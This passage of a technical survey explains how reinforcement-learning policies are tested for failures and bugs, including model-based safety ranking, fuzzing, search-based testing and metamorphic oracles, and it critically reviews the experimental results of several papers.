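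*I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a similar problem with HIGHLIGHTS. If two agents act alike in important states, their summaries look alike, even if one agent is much better overall.

A ranking of single states can also miss decisions that matter only in combination, for example when the policy can correct one bad move but not two. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) ranks groups of states instead. It scores each group by the average reward when the policy chooses the actions in that group's states and the default action is used in all others.

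### Calculating importance from an environment model

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) calculates importance from a model of the environment instead of relying on the policy's own values. The tester provides the model, a safety requirement such as "never enter the lava", and a threshold δ for the probability of meeting it. The policy must be *deterministic* and *memoryless*, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state, whatever happened before.

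The method calculates two estimates for each state. The *optimistic estimate* e_opt(s) is the probability of staying safe if the policy makes the safest choice in every state the tester hasn't checked yet. The *pessimistic estimate* e_pes(s) assumes the most dangerous choice in each of those states. In the model, the policy's real probability of staying safe must lie between the two.

For each action, the achievable safety is the average of the optimistic estimates for the states that may follow:

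e_opt(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × e_opt(s′).

The rank of a state is the largest difference in achievable safety between two actions:

rank(s) = max over a, a′ of [e_opt(s, a) − e_opt(s, a′)].

This is the best-minus-worst score again, but for safety instead of reward, and it assumes the safest possible play afterwards instead of the policy's own. The method then repeats the following steps:

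1. Calculate both estimates for every state with *model checking*, a technique for working out such probabilities from a model.
2. Mark a state as safe if e_pes(s) ≥ δ, and as failing if e_opt(s) < δ.
3. Stop if the two estimates are close enough in every state.
4. Rank the states and ask the policy which action it takes in the m highest-ranked ones.
5. Remove the actions that the policy did not choose in those states from the model, and return to step 1.

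The inequality for failing states must be strict, as it is in the paper's algorithm. The accompanying text uses ≤, which would mark every state as failing when the threshold is 1, because no probability is higher than 1.

In the lava grid, a move into the lava has an achievable safety of 0 and every other move has 1. The four cells next to the lava therefore have rank 1, and all the others have rank 0. The tester first asks for the policy's action in those four cells. If none of the actions leads into the lava, the agent can't enter it from anywhere, so four queries verify all 23 cells other than the lava and the goal.

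### One round by hand

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the tester checks one state per round. Three states have the following values:

| State | Achievable safety, best action | Achievable safety, worst action | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Y | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The method immediately marks Z as failing because even the safest play gives only 0.05. No choice there can make a difference, so Z's rank is 0 and the tester doesn't query it.

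X has the highest rank, so the tester checks what the policy does there. If the policy takes the worse action, the method removes the better action from the model, e_opt(X) drops to 0.40, and X becomes a failing state.

This can change the ranks of earlier states. Suppose the better action in Y leads to X half of the time, and otherwise to a state with an achievable safety of 0.91. When the achievable safety of X falls from 0.99 to 0.40, the action's achievable safety falls from 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.95 to 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.655. If the other action in Y avoids X, its achievable safety stays at 0.94. The other action is now the better one, and the rank of Y rises from 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 to 0.94 − 0.655 = 0.285.

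The tester therefore checks Y next. If the policy takes the action that leads to X, Y also becomes a failing state, and states that lead to Y may move up the ranking. In this way, the failing region grows backwards from the original mistake. If the policy had taken the better action in X, the optimistic estimates would not have changed, and Y would have kept its rank of 0.01.

### What the experiments found

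Pranger and colleagues first tested the method on a grid with lava surrounded by slippery tiles. The grid has 49 cells and the agent can face four directions, which gives 196 states. The agent had to avoid the lava with certainty. One policy was trained from a single starting state. The method queried this policy in only 33 states to classify all 196, and found 145 safe and 51 failing. Without the ranking, the same procedure had to query the policy in almost every state. A second policy was trained from random starting states, and a single round of testing showed that it was safe in every state where safety was possible.

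The next test used policies for a drone that had to avoid buildings in the wind, with 25,517 states and a required safety of 0.95. At the lowest wind setting, the method took about 270 seconds with the ranking and 1,793 seconds without it. The relative advantage was smaller at the highest setting, where the method took 2,422 seconds with the ranking and 4,016 without it. The queries took about 0.02 seconds in total at the lowest setting, so nearly all of the time was spent on computation.

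The drone policies came from a method designed to make them safe, but in the two strongest winds the tests still found 15 and 775 states where a policy was unsafe and a safer choice existed. In the setting with only 15 such states, out of more than 25,000, random testing produced an average of 613 failed tests. Most of those failures probably came from states that no policy could make safe, or from bad luck with the wind.

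The method can also test performance by using expected reward instead of the probability of staying safe. Pranger and colleagues used a map of part of Barcelona with 426 states, where an agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down one-way streets. The ranking reduced the running time from 36.8 to 24.7 seconds for a policy with mistakes at several crossings, but saved no time for a policy that behaved optimally everywhere.

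The largest test was the Atari game *Skiing*, with about 2.2 million states. To reduce the number of tests, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar high-ranked states into clusters and ran the policy from a random 20% of the states in each. A cluster counted as failing if any of these runs broke the safety requirement, and as safe otherwise. This required up to five times fewer tests than checking states individually, about the saving expected from testing one state in five. The policy avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle.

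### How far the guarantee extends

Without clustering, the method can prove that a policy meets a safety requirement in states where nobody has tested it. Most other testing methods can't do this, but the proof depends on several conditions.

The proof applies only to the model, so small errors in the model can make its conclusion wrong for the real system. Suppose a route takes 100 steps and the model gives each step an independent 0.05% chance of an accident. The probability of staying safe is then 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.951, and the policy meets a requirement of 0.95. If the real chance is 0.1% per step, the probability is only about 0.905. Checking the proof would not reveal this error, because every calculation in it uses the model's figure of 0.05%.

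The policy also has to be deterministic. If a policy takes a fatal action 10% of the time, a single query has a 90% chance of showing a harmless one. The method would then remove the fatal action from the model and might declare the state safe. A tester who can read the policy's action probabilities could make the model more accurate by including them. Pranger and colleagues leave stochastic policies to future work. If the network has memory, the state would also have to include the memory's contents, which could make the state space enormous.

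Clustering gives up the guarantee completely. In a cluster of 25 states, the method tests five. If the policy fails in one of the 25, the tests miss it 80% of the time, and the method marks all 25 as safe. Even if the policy fails in five of them, the chance of missing all five is about 29%. The method can also make the opposite error, because one failed test makes it mark the whole cluster as unsafe. Like coverage cells, clusters work best if the policy acts alike in similar situations.

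Calculating the optimistic estimates also gives the safest action in every state of the model. A learned policy can still be useful, because it may also need to be fast or comfortable, while the model only has to describe what is relevant to safety. After testing, a program can also use the model to block dangerous actions while the policy runs, which is known as *shielding*.

The main practical obstacle is obtaining a model. Pranger and colleagues hope to use models learned from data, including for environments with continuous states and actions. The clustering approach in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* is one way to build them, but errors in such a model would carry over to any proof based on it.

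*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a Markov decision process while the policy trains and uses this model to block risky actions. Learning how a randomly moving opponent behaves took more data than learning where fixed obstacles were. The paper also tested robust estimates, which allow for uncertainty about the true probabilities, but these did not always lead to safer policies.

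## Searching for failures automatically

Few simulators come with a table of next-state probabilities, but almost any simulator can run a policy again and again. Automated search uses these runs to look for failures directly. It repeats the same loop until the budget runs out:

1. Choose a setting, such as a starting position, the shape of a track or the number of other cars.
2. Run the policy from there to the end of the episode.
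3. Score the run, and record a failure if the oracle reports one.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next setting.

Random testing is the simplest version and ignores the scores. If a policy fails in a fraction p of the settings, random testing needs 1/p episodes on average to find a failure, or 1,000 for a policy that fails once in a thousand. Guided searches are meant to need fewer episodes, and they differ mainly in what guides them.

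Many earlier tools for testing neural networks altered a single input and counted a changed output as an error. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, showed why this works badly for policies. They took a trained driving policy that made 100 decisions per run and forced it to steer fully left or right at random moments. Forcing one decision per run caused no collisions in 1,000 runs. Even when they replaced half of the decisions, only 11.5% of the runs ended in a collision. They therefore count only crashes and similarly severe outcomes as failures. They also change only the starting state, because altering a state in the middle of an episode can produce a sequence that could never happen.

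### Low reward and unfamiliar sequences

*Fuzzing* is an established technique for testing ordinary software. A fuzzer makes small random changes to inputs, runs the software on them, and keeps the promising ones for further changes. MDPFuzz, a tool by Pang and colleagues, does this with a pool of starting states. For each state, it runs an extra episode to estimate the *sensitivity*, which is how much the total reward changes when the starting state shifts slightly. It then picks states to change next with probability proportional to their sensitivity. If the pool has three states with sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%.

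The changed state joins the pool if its run earned less reward than the original, or if the run went through an unfamiliar sequence of states. To measure familiarity, MDPFuzz estimates a probability density for the whole sequence:

d = p(s₀) × product over t of [p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)].

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one, and the program can multiply them because of the Markov property. The densities come from two *Gaussian mixture models*, which describe data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds. One model describes single states and the other pairs of successive states. A low d means earlier tests produced few similar sequences, so d can be used to measure how well the tests have covered the possible situations.

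Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of five policies, which drove cars, avoided collisions between aircraft or played games. It found 598 crash sequences, with more than 80 for each policy. Retraining on these sequences removed 79% of the crashes. MDPFuzz also found more failures than a version without the familiarity measure, which suggests that looking for new sequences helps.

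Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, came to the opposite conclusion. They first reviewed the original code and found serious errors. In a game where several agents cooperate, the pool stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The state kept changing during the episode, so the pool filled with final states, and later tests started from episodes that were already over. For a walking robot, about one in five attempts to change the starting state left it the same. The code included the version without the familiarity measure for only one policy, and that version still calculated familiarity without using it. This slowed it down, which matters when both versions have the same twelve hours to run.

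The researchers then rewrote the tool from its published description, added three environments to the original four, and tried different settings for the familiarity measure. MDPFuzz still found failures, but the version without the measure did better in most cases. An unfamiliar sequence can be harmless, which was also a problem with neuron coverage.

### Combining recorded episodes

Running the policy often takes more time and computation than any other part of the loop. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reduce the number of runs by building new episodes out of recorded ones. Their tool, STARLA, is a genetic algorithm in which each member of the population is a whole episode, stored as a list of states and actions. It joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another at a point where both pass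 through similar states.

Two states count as similar if the policy's own action values, rounded up to multiples of a chosen width d, agree for every action:

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for every action a.

With d = 1, a state with the values 4.2 and 7.9 gives 5 and 8, as does a state with 4.6 and 7.3, so STARLA puts both in the same *abstract state*. A state with 3.9 and 7.3 gives 4 and 8 and stays separate. This grouping can go wrong if the policy's values are wrong. For example, a policy that has learned to treat lava as ordinary floor gives cells A and B in the lava grid almost the same values, so STARLA would treat them as interchangeable.

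A *random forest*, which takes a vote among many decision trees, can also use the abstract states to predict failures. It learns which abstract states tend to occur in recorded episodes that fail. Its accuracy depends heavily on the width d. In cart-pole, the forest classified 63% of episodes correctly with 195,073 abstract states, 97% with 1,035, and 77% with four.

STARLA favours episodes with low reward, a high predicted probability of failure, or decisions where the policy's two most likely actions were nearly tied. It also occasionally alters one state in an episode and runs the policy from there. After at most ten rounds, it runs the resulting episodes to check whether the policy behaves that way. If the policy chooses a different action from the recorded one, STARLA gives it the recorded state instead, and drops the episode if the action still differs.

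Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this substitution by noting that the two states were usually similar. In cart-pole, the cosine distance between them was below 0.25 in 94% of cases. But that is a loose standard, because cosine distance compares only the direction of two lists of numbers, and directions that differ by 41 degrees still meet it. Some of the reported failures may therefore depend on the policy being given a state that it was not in.

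| Task | Episodes per method | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-pole, counting the initial episodes | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car, counting the initial episodes | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

In *Mountain Car*, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and a failure meant going over the opposite edge. In cart-pole, a failure meant the cart left the track. STARLA needs random episodes to start from, and when these count towards the budget, its advantage falls from 32% to 25% in cart-pole and from 19.5% to 11% in Mountain Car.

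The tested policies were also poor. About a third of random cart-pole episodes failed, so a tester could have found hundreds of failures without guidance, and we can learn little from the experiment about policies that rarely fail. Zolfagharian and colleagues also trained decision trees on the results to obtain readable rules, which may be more useful to developers. One rule described a cart close to the right-hand border with the pole leaning steeply to the right, where the policy can save the pole only by driving off the track.

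### Testing where a search had to back up

Tappler and colleagues (2022) begin with a search that does not involve the tested policy. Biagiola and Tonella (2023) summarise the method in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. A program searches for a solution to the task by following one sequence of actions as far as it can. When it reaches an unsafe end, it backs up and tries another action. A *boundary state* is a state from which one action led to an unsafe end and another allowed the program to continue. The tester replays the program's solution up to a boundary state and then lets the policy take over.

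Suppose the program starts at B in the lava grid and always tries moving right first, then down. The first move enters the lava, so the program backs up, moves down, and then goes right three times to the goal. B is now a boundary state, and the policy that walks right there fails the test. The solution also passes through D, where moving up would enter the lava. But the program reaches the goal without trying that move, so D does not become a test, even though the policy is wrong there too.

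Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, write that nothing guarantees the search will find boundary states, and that solving the task by search can take a lot of computation. But the method finds high-stakes decisions without needing the policy's values or an environment model. The tests also do not depend on the policy, so a developer can run them on later versions.

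### Predicting failures before running the policy

Training leaves a record of the settings in which the policy succeeded and failed. Biagiola and Tonella use this record to train a small network that predicts from the setting alone whether the policy will fail. This *surrogate model* replaces the simulator during the search. Their tool, Indago, changes a setting step by step to raise the predicted probability of failure, and runs the policy only on the best result. It chooses what to change by calculating which number in the setting most influences the prediction. In a parking task, for example, this could be the direction the car faces at the start.

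They tested one policy that parked a car, one that kept a humanoid robot walking, and one that drove round a track. Each method proposed 100 settings, and the table gives the average number of failures over ten repetitions. The two Indago versions in the table started from settings in which the policy had failed late in training.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| random settings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
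| many random settings, keeping the one with the highest predicted failure | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, improving one setting at a time | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The surrogate models were inaccurate. In driving, only a quarter of the settings the model labelled as failures actually were, and it detected just 12% of all failures. The search still worked because even weak predictions were much better than chance at indicating which changes make a track harder. However, a search guided by such a model may never reach the kinds of failure the model misses.

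Biagiola and Tonella also tried rerunning the settings in which the policy had failed later in training. This found 31 failures in parking, more than any version of Indago, and 13 in driving. Rerunning them takes very little work, so a developer who has the training record should probably try it first. It stops working once the policy has learned to handle its old failures. In a second experiment, with easier training settings, it found averages of 1, 1 and 2 failures in the three tasks, while Indago found 3, 12 and 10. Indago did this by predicting how close the policy came to failing, measured for example by how far the car strayed from the middle of the track.

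### Looking for different kinds of failure

Many of the failures a search finds may be repeats of the same failure. Biagiola and Tonella grouped the car's paths in failing episodes and measured how evenly the failures were spread over the groups, from 0% if all were in one group to 100% if every group had the same number. The 42 driving failures from the genetic algorithm scored 13%, although the tracks were very varied. The 11 failures from the other version scored 87%, so they are probably more informative for a developer.

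Mazouni and colleagues build variety into the search itself. The tester chooses two features that describe how an episode went. For a lunar lander, these were the place where it first touches the ground and its vertical speed at that moment. The MAP-Elites algorithm divides these features into a 50-by-50 grid and keeps the run with the lowest reward in each cell. It then makes small changes to the settings of these runs to search for a bad run of every kind instead of the worst run overall. Novelty Search, a related algorithm, selects runs whose features differ from earlier ones, regardless of reward.

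Each method ran 5,000 tests per task with each of ten random seeds. The other two tasks were *Bipedal Walker*, in which a robot walks over obstacles, and *Taxi*, in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger on a grid map. The table compares the number of failures each method found with the number found by random testing.

| Method | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | up to 206% more | 30% more | up to 12% more |
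| Novelty Search | up to 152% more | 56% more | 23% fewer |
| MDPFuzz | about the same | 17% more | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing in every task. In Lunar Lander, it also filled 189% more cells with failures than random testing, but in the other two tasks its failures were not clearly more varied.

Even the Lunar Lander result depends on the measure of variety. Mazouni and colleagues also compared the final states of the failing episodes, and those from MAP-Elites and Novelty Search were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. The researchers suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. Whether this counts as one fault or several depends on the features the tester chose, and coverage grids have the same problem.

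### Starting with the hardest settings

People often know what makes a task difficult before running any tests. A pole is harder to balance if the cart is already moving fast, and a road is harder to drive on with more vehicles. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses this knowledge in a method called Prior Random Testing. The tester names the hardest value of each number in the starting setting. The method tries those values early and spreads its tests evenly over the rest of the range. It does not use the results of earlier tests, so it could produce the whole list of settings before the policy runs.

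When tests differ in a single number, the method places each new test as far as possible from the existing ones. Suppose the number ranges from 0 to 1 and there are already tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes at 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest test. The one after that goes at 0.5, the midpoint of the widest gap, which is only 0.2 from the nearest test. A point between two tests can be at most half the gap from the nearest one, while a point at the end of the range can use the full distance. The method therefore tests the ends early, and in many tasks the hardest settings are there.

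If the hard values are in the middle of the range, the method moves the tests meant for the ends to the middle. On a range from 0 to 1, it replaces a value t with 0.5 − t in the lower half and 1.5 − t in the upper half, so both 0 and 1 become 0.5. The method also shifts each test by a small random amount. Testers can make these shifts smaller if they are more confident about which values are hard.

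With many numbers, finding the farthest point exactly takes too long, so the method fixes one number at a time. It picks the number with the widest gap relative to its range, chooses a value for it, and keeps only the earlier tests closest to that value. It then repeats this for the remaining numbers. With 10,000 earlier tests and four numbers, it keeps about a tenth each time, so about 1,000 tests remain after the first number, 100 after the second and 10 after the third.

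Lin and colleagues tested policies that rarely failed. In 100,000 random tests there were 226 failures in cart-pole, 164 in Lunar Lander, 56 in Mountain Car and 112 for a humanoid robot whose starting pose takes 47 numbers to describe. They compared their method with random testing, MDPFuzz, MAP-Elites, a second fuzzer called CureFuzz, and G-Model, which generates settings with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The table shows how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

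| Method | Cart-pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. This agrees with the reduction of over 50% claimed in the abstract, though the figure elsewhere in the paper is at least 40%. But with 20 repetitions, chance could have affected these results considerably. The humanoid policy fails 112 times in 100,000, so random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find a failure, not the 1,261 reported. Measured against 893, the reduction is only 41%. Prior Random Testing's advantage over CureFuzz and MAP-Elites on the humanoid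 could also be due to chance.

MDPFuzz seemed to win clearly in Mountain Car, but Lin and colleagues apparently did not count the 2,000 successful episodes they first ran to fill its pool. With those included, it would have needed far more tests than Prior Random Testing. For the humanoid, MDPFuzz took about 553 seconds to analyse a single test, so Lin and colleagues switched off the familiarity measure. They cite the replicability study as having found the measure effective but slow, although that study concluded that the measure does not lead to more faults.

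The hard values do not have to be exact, but errors slow the search. In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues named the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, as the hardest start. The failures were near −0.3, and the method needed several times as many tests in Mountain Car as in cart-pole or Lunar Lander.

They also mapped the failures of policies from eight training algorithms, with up to 100,000 tests each, in every task except the humanoid one. In each task, many failures formed solid blocks in the regions people had named as hard, whichever algorithm had trained the policy. Other failures were isolated points elsewhere. Prior Random Testing finds the blocks quickly, but it finds the isolated points only by spreading its tests evenly, which is much slower.

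### When reward gives no direction

Lin and colleagues argue that reward is a poor guide for finding failures in well-trained policies. In cart-pole, every successful episode earns exactly 500, so the score does not distinguish a near miss from an easy success. All three methods that use reward needed more tests than random testing. In Lunar Lander, many safe settings in the middle of the range have low rewards, which can draw the search away from the failures. In Mountain Car, by contrast, low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz and MAP-Elites both found them sooner than random testing did, not counting the episodes that filled MDPFuzz's pool.

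This is a good argument against relying on reward, but testers can use other scores. In cart-pole, the largest angle the pole reached would show how close the policy came to dropping it. Biagiola and Tonella used the car's distance from the middle of the track in the same way. Someone has to decide what counts as a near miss, but Prior Random Testing also relies on someone's judgement of what is hard.

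Counting tests until the first failure also puts some methods at a disadvantage. In the study by Mazouni and colleagues, MAP-Elites began with 1,000 random tests. A policy that fails 164 times in 100,000 has about an 81% chance of failing at least once in that many random tests, before the guided search begins. This may explain why MAP-Elites took about as long as random testing to find a first failure in Lunar Lander, but found up to three times as many failures over 5,000 tests in the other study. The time to the first failure is the right measure if one failure is enough to reject a policy. But developers who want examples for retraining need many different failures, so a method that starts slowly may suit them better.

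Someone who tests the hardest settings first can miss failures in easier ones. Lin and colleagues cite work by Eniser and colleagues in which agents passed a difficult task and failed an easier one. According to Mazouni and colleagues, that group's method takes a setting the policy has solved, makes it easier, and reports a bug if the policy now fails. Blüml and colleagues also found that the Atari agents they tested did worse when the games became easier. Such failures occur because the situation is unfamiliar.

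Spreading the remaining tests evenly helps with this, but only for the numbers the tester chose to vary. An even spread of starting positions and speeds in *Pong* would never include an opponent whose paddle stands still.

### When a search finds nothing

In Mountain Car, 19 of the 20 searches with G-Model ended after 100,000 tests each without finding a failure, although the same policy failed 56 times in 100,000 random tests. A tester who saw only those 1.9 million successes might have declared the policy safe. Lin and colleagues report that the generator did not train properly and proposed settings outside the permitted range, which they moved to the nearest boundary. The failures were near the middle of the range.

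A tester can calculate an upper limit on a policy's failure rate from a run of successful random tests, because each random test has the same chance of hitting a failure. The same number of successes in a guided search doesn't give such a limit, because the search chooses its tests by a rule of its own. The number of failures it finds doesn't give a rate either. For the same driving policy, 42 of 100 settings from Indago's genetic algorithm led to failures, compared with one of 100 random settings.

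A search also cannot find failures that depend on something it never varies. Mazouni and colleagues kept the landscape in Lunar Lander fixed and changed only the initial push on the spacecraft, so even testing every possible push would not have shown how the policy lands on other terrain.

When a search finds no failures, a tester can make that result more informative by running the same search, with the same budget, on a policy with known failures, such as a copy from earlier in training. If the search finds those failures, it would probably have found similar ones in the new policy, but it may still miss other kinds. In cart-pole, MAP-Elites found many failures but missed those that occur when the cart starts at the far left with almost no speed, and Lin and colleagues think these would have been hard to find even with more tests.

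## Deciding whether a failure is the policy's fault

Suppose a search tool starts a test with the car one metre from a wall, driving towards it at 50 km/h. The car reaches the wall in about 0.07 seconds and crashes whatever the policy does. The oracle correctly reports a failure, but retraining could not prevent it. A search for crashes can easily fill its results with such states.

MDPFuzz, the fuzzer from the previous section, limits how far it changes a starting state to avoid impossible situations. Enişer (2025) objects in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* that these limits are hard to set for complex tasks and can leave parts of the state space unexplored. The alternative is to allow any state and check afterwards whether the policy could have avoided the failure.

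### What counts as a bug

*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer et al., 2022) defines a *bug* as a state from which some other policy would do better. In the notation of the first section, a state s is a bug if V(s) differs from V∗(s). Both values measure a *testing objective*, which the tester chooses and need not match the training reward. For example, if a car's policy learned to balance safety, comfort and speed but the tester checks only whether it avoids crashes, the policy isn't at fault for arriving a minute later than a perfect driver would.

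Separating a policy's bugs from unavoidable failures can completely change the result of a test. Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural policies on standard planning problems. In the Spanner domain, each problem had an average of 143 test states, and the policy reached the goal from only three of them. A tester who counted failures would have rejected the policy, but none of the failures was a bug, because no plan could reach the goal from those states. In another domain, about 1% of the failures were bugs. In six others, every failure was a bug, because the agent could undo any action, so a solution always existed.

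### Why only a better solution proves a bug

An exact check for bugs requires V∗, so it is as hard as solving the task. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore examine what a tester can conclude from bounds on the best result. When the goal is to use as few steps as possible, an *optimistic bound* is a number of steps that no plan can beat, and a *pessimistic bound* is a number that some plan is known to achieve.

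Suppose the policy needs 12 steps to reach the goal from a certain state.

| What the tester knows | Steps in the best plan | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| another plan takes 9 steps | 9 or fewer | bug, wasting at least 3 steps |
| no plan can take fewer than 12 | exactly 12 | no bug |
| the bounds are 8 and 14 | 8 to 12 | undecided, wasting at most 4 steps |

In the last row, the 14-step plan doesn't prove a bug, because the policy's own run takes only 12 steps. The optimistic bound of 8 doesn't prove one either, because there may be no plan that short. Steinmetz and colleagues show that, in general, with bounds alone a tester can prove a bug only by finding a better solution than the policy's. Optimistic bounds can still show that the policy isn't at fault, or limit how much worse it can be than the best solution.

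If the policy needs 4 steps from one state and 14 from the state next to it, something looks wrong. If the agent can step from the second state back to the first, doing so and then following the policy takes only 5 steps, which is already better than 14. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that whenever such a comparison between two states can establish a bug from the bounds, the pessimistic bound for the second state is enough by itself.

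Their practical oracles therefore look for better plans. One tries every possible pair of first moves and lets the policy continue from there. Another passes the policy's plan to Aras, a program that shortens plans, and a third retraces the agent's steps as in the example above. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, these oracles found a better plan for 49%, 20% and 5% of the runs that reached the goal. In Transport, a delivery task, the figures were 37%, 49% and 1.5%. The real share of wasteful runs may be higher, because a better plan may exist even when an oracle finds none. In a closer look at two of the domains, obtaining a meaningful number of bugs took hours.

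### Making the task easier

This is one form of the *oracle problem*, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of judging an output when the right one is unknown, ambiguous or would take too many resources to obtain. A common response is *metamorphic testing*, which covers any check that compares several runs, such as the invariance tests in CheckList. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates it with a program that calculates factorials. A tester who doesn't know the factorial of 20 can still check that the program's answer for 21 is 21 times its answer for 20.

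*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) applies metamorphic testing to whole episodes. The tester *relaxes* a state, changing it to make the task easier, for example by removing an obstacle. If the policy succeeds in the harder state but fails in the easier one, the easier state is a bug.

The argument also works with probabilities. Suppose the policy crashes in 10% of runs in heavy traffic and in 30% after the tester removes one car. The best possible policy crashes at most 10% of the time in the heavy traffic, because the tested policy already does that well. With one car fewer, the best policy can't do worse. The tested policy could therefore avoid at least 20 of its 30 percentage points. With P for the tested policy's probability of failing and P∗ for the lowest that any policy can achieve, this is

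P(easier) > P(harder) ≥ P∗(harder) ≥ P∗(easier).

The tester has to be right that the change makes the task easier. In the driving game that Eniser and colleagues used, the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes, so any moves that avoided a crash still avoid one after a car is removed. In real traffic, removing a slow lorry might let the cars behind it speed up, which could make the supposedly easier state more dangerous.

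The change should also be small, because a good policy rarely fails in a state much easier than one it has solved, and a policy that fails in one state rarely succeeds in a much harder one. Eniser and colleagues therefore make one small change at a time and try up to 500 such changes for each state.

The oracle gives no verdict on a policy that fails in both versions. In the lava grid, the flawed policy walks right from B into the lava. If the tester adds a second lava cell elsewhere and the policy still walks right, it fails in the harder grid too, and the oracle misses an obvious bug. *Gimitest* (2026) notes more generally that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

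People chose the relaxations in these experiments by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) derives them automatically for planning tasks, using *simulation relations*. In a simulation relation, every move available in the harder state has a counterpart in the easier one, and the two resulting states are related in the same way. This method needs a model of the task, while the original method needs only a simulator.

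### Comparing runs that depend on chance

In a random environment, the policy may fail in the easier state through bad luck. Eniser and colleagues handle this in two ways. The faster one is to give the simulator the same random seed for both runs, so that the same moves lead to the same chance events. If the policy fails and another policy would have succeeded with that seed, they call the run a *seed-bug*.

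A seed-bug is not always a real bug. Suppose 1% of runs in the left lane and 5% in the right lane end in a crash, and the policy chooses the left. With some seeds it crashes there, although the right lane would have been clear. Those runs are seed-bugs even though the policy chose the safer lane.

The slower way is to run the policy 50 times from each state and compare the failure rates. This is the right comparison, but estimates from 50 runs are noisy. Suppose the policy fails in 5 of 50 runs from the easier state. From a harder state where its true failure rate is 20%, it still has about a 2% chance of failing in fewer than 5 of 50 runs. The oracle reports a bug as soon as the policy appears to fail less often from one harder state, so with 500 such states a false report is almost certain. Eniser and colleagues leave confidence bounds for these estimates to future work.

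The experiments tested one trained policy in each of three games, with eight 24-hour runs per game. The table gives the average number of seed-bugs among the test states.

| Game | How the task becomes easier | What is random during a run | Seed-bugs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | remove a car ahead | cars enter and leave the road | 71.2 of 79.8 |
| Lunar Lander | lower the ground | force of the engines | 59.1, total unknown |
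| Bipedal Walker | smooth the ground | nothing | 13.3, total unknown |

Only Highway was small enough to calculate the true number of bugs, which was 588.7. The method with 50 runs reported 553.2. Both figures are much higher than the number of seed-bugs because they include states where the policy happened to succeed with the chosen seed but fails more often than necessary. A simpler oracle, which required the policy to make the same first decision in both states, found only 40.3 of the seed-bugs in Highway.

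In Lunar Lander, a separate search showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable. When Eniser and colleagues checked the seed-bugs in that game with repeated runs, 98% also counted as bugs. The shortcut therefore seems reasonable for debugging, although the exact percentage is uncertain because the checks were noisy.

### Finding the decision that caused the failure

A developer who finds a bug knows that something goes wrong after a certain state, but not which decision to fix. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) address this problem for safety requirements in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid danger from there, whatever the outcomes of its actions. A *fault* is a decision by the tested policy that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

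In one of their tasks, a truck must not drive past the end of a line. Suppose that in each step the truck can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged, and then moves as many cells as its new speed. If the brakes always work, a truck with speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 cells to stop.

| Step | Cells left | Speed | Cells needed to stop | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 | accelerate |
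| 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 | keep speed |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | accelerate |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | brake |

The truck then moves three cells and passes the end. The states in steps 1 to 3 are all bugs, since a different policy could still have stopped the truck in time. The fault is the decision to accelerate in step 3. In step 4, as with the car in front of the wall, braking is sensible but too late, so a developer who looked only at this last decision would find nothing to correct.

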